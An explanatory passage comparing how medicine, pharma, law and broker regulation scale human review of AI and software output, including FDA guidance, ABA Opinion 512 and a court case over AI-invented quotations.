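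The grid comes closer than most schemes to matching autonomy to stakes, since one axis describes the harm at issue and the other describes how directly the software's output leads to action. Unlike a risk matrix, it has no axis for probability. A stroke program stays in category IV whether it misreads one scan in ten or one in ten thousand, though its developer needs evidence of accuracy to get it onto the market.

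Because the category depends on the software's intended use, the developer can change it by describing a smaller role for the software. But a tired doctor may treat software meant to inform a decision as if it made the decision. The software then has the effect of a category IV product with the controls of a category II one.

### The FDA's 2026 position on software for doctors

Since 2016, American law has excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. To be excluded, the software must support a health professional rather than a patient, analyse medical information other than images or signals, and let the professional review the basis for its recommendation so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

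The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software that gave one specific recommendation, rather than a list of options, as a device. Under its January 2026 guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Urgent decisions are still a problem, because a doctor with a minute to act can't review the basis for the advice.

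The change makes some sense, since adding a second option that no doctor would choose doesn't protect anyone. But it makes the doctor's check more important, because one recommendation is easier to accept without thinking than three, and a doctor who has access to the reasons may not read them.

### MSD's five levels of agency

The pharmaceutical company MSD uses agents to help produce clinical trial protocols and to reduce work on clinical documentation and quality review. Its approval routes for agents range from a light process to a technical review, and its policy covers 75,000 employees. According to IMDA, the five levels of agency depend on factors such as what an agent may do, which data it can access and how closely people oversee it.

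The factors IMDA mentions describe the agent rather than the document it works on. An agent that can only draft text might get a low level even if it drafts trial protocols, where a wrong dose could injure participants. MSD's other procedures presumably address that risk, as trial protocols go through scientific and ethical review whoever writes them. A company without such reviews would also need to rate the document.

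### Law: checking that depends on the task

The American Bar Association (ABA) published Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI in July 2024. It interprets the ABA's model rules of conduct, on which most states base their own. Under the opinion, lawyers may use AI, but how much they must check its output depends on the tool and the task.

A tool built for legal work may need less checking when a lawyer uses it to generate ideas, particularly if she has good experience with it. Under the opinion, a lawyer who wants AI summaries of many long contracts also doesn't necessarily have to read them all if she has checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set against the contracts and found them accurate. Before submitting anything to a court, however, she must review the AI's analysis and citations and correct any errors.

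The contract example is one of the few places where a professional body lets measured performance replace item-by-item review, but the opinion gives no sample size. Suppose the lawyer checks the summaries of 60 of 2,000 contracts and finds no mistakes. When a sample has no errors, the highest plausible error rate is about 3 divided by the sample size, so up to 5% of the summaries, or about 100, could still be wrong. That may be acceptable if she wants to know which contracts mention arbitration. If one missed clause could prevent the purchase of a company, she should test more summaries or read the important contracts herself.

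### Invented citations

A lawyer can easily check a citation by looking up the case, but filings with AI-invented material still reach the courts. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about such filings. It had passed 500 cases by November 2025 and was growing by several a day. The database includes people who represented themselves and had no legal training. It can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many invented cases went unnoticed.

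In September 2025 a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 in *Noland v. Land of the Free*. Of the 23 quotations from court decisions in his opening brief, 21 were invented. He said he wrote the drafts, used ChatGPT to improve them, and ran the text through other AI tools to look for errors. He did not read the improved version before filing it.

Checking all 23 quotations at five minutes each would have taken about two hours. The opposing lawyers had good reason to look for mistakes, but they apparently didn't notice the invented quotations until the court raised the matter, and the court refused to award them their legal fees. Three checks therefore failed: the other AI tools didn't stop the false quotations, the author didn't read his own brief, and his opponents seem to have relied on his signature.

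### Who signs, and whether good work earns less review

| Field | What sets the tier | Who is responsible | Can good performance reduce review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brokers' communications | Audience and content | A registered principal and the firm | Slightly now; more under FINRA's proposal |
| Drug promotion | The drug's approval route and the claims | The company, usually after three kinds of review | Advance submission can end, but because of the drug rather than the writer's record |
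| Medical software | The condition and the role of the output | The manufacturer for the software, the clinician for her decision | Not by changing the category in the grid |
| Legal work | The tool and the task | The lawyer | Yes for tasks such as contract summaries; no for court filings |

A lawyer can test a contract tool right away on documents she already has. A broker's record takes longer to build and reflects the firm more than its software. If a firm with ten clean years replaces its copywriters with a language model, its history, the eighth factor on FINRA's list, will still look excellent even though the model has no record. The list also includes the preparer's qualifications, so the firm should treat the model as a new employee and have a principal approve its texts until it has its own record.
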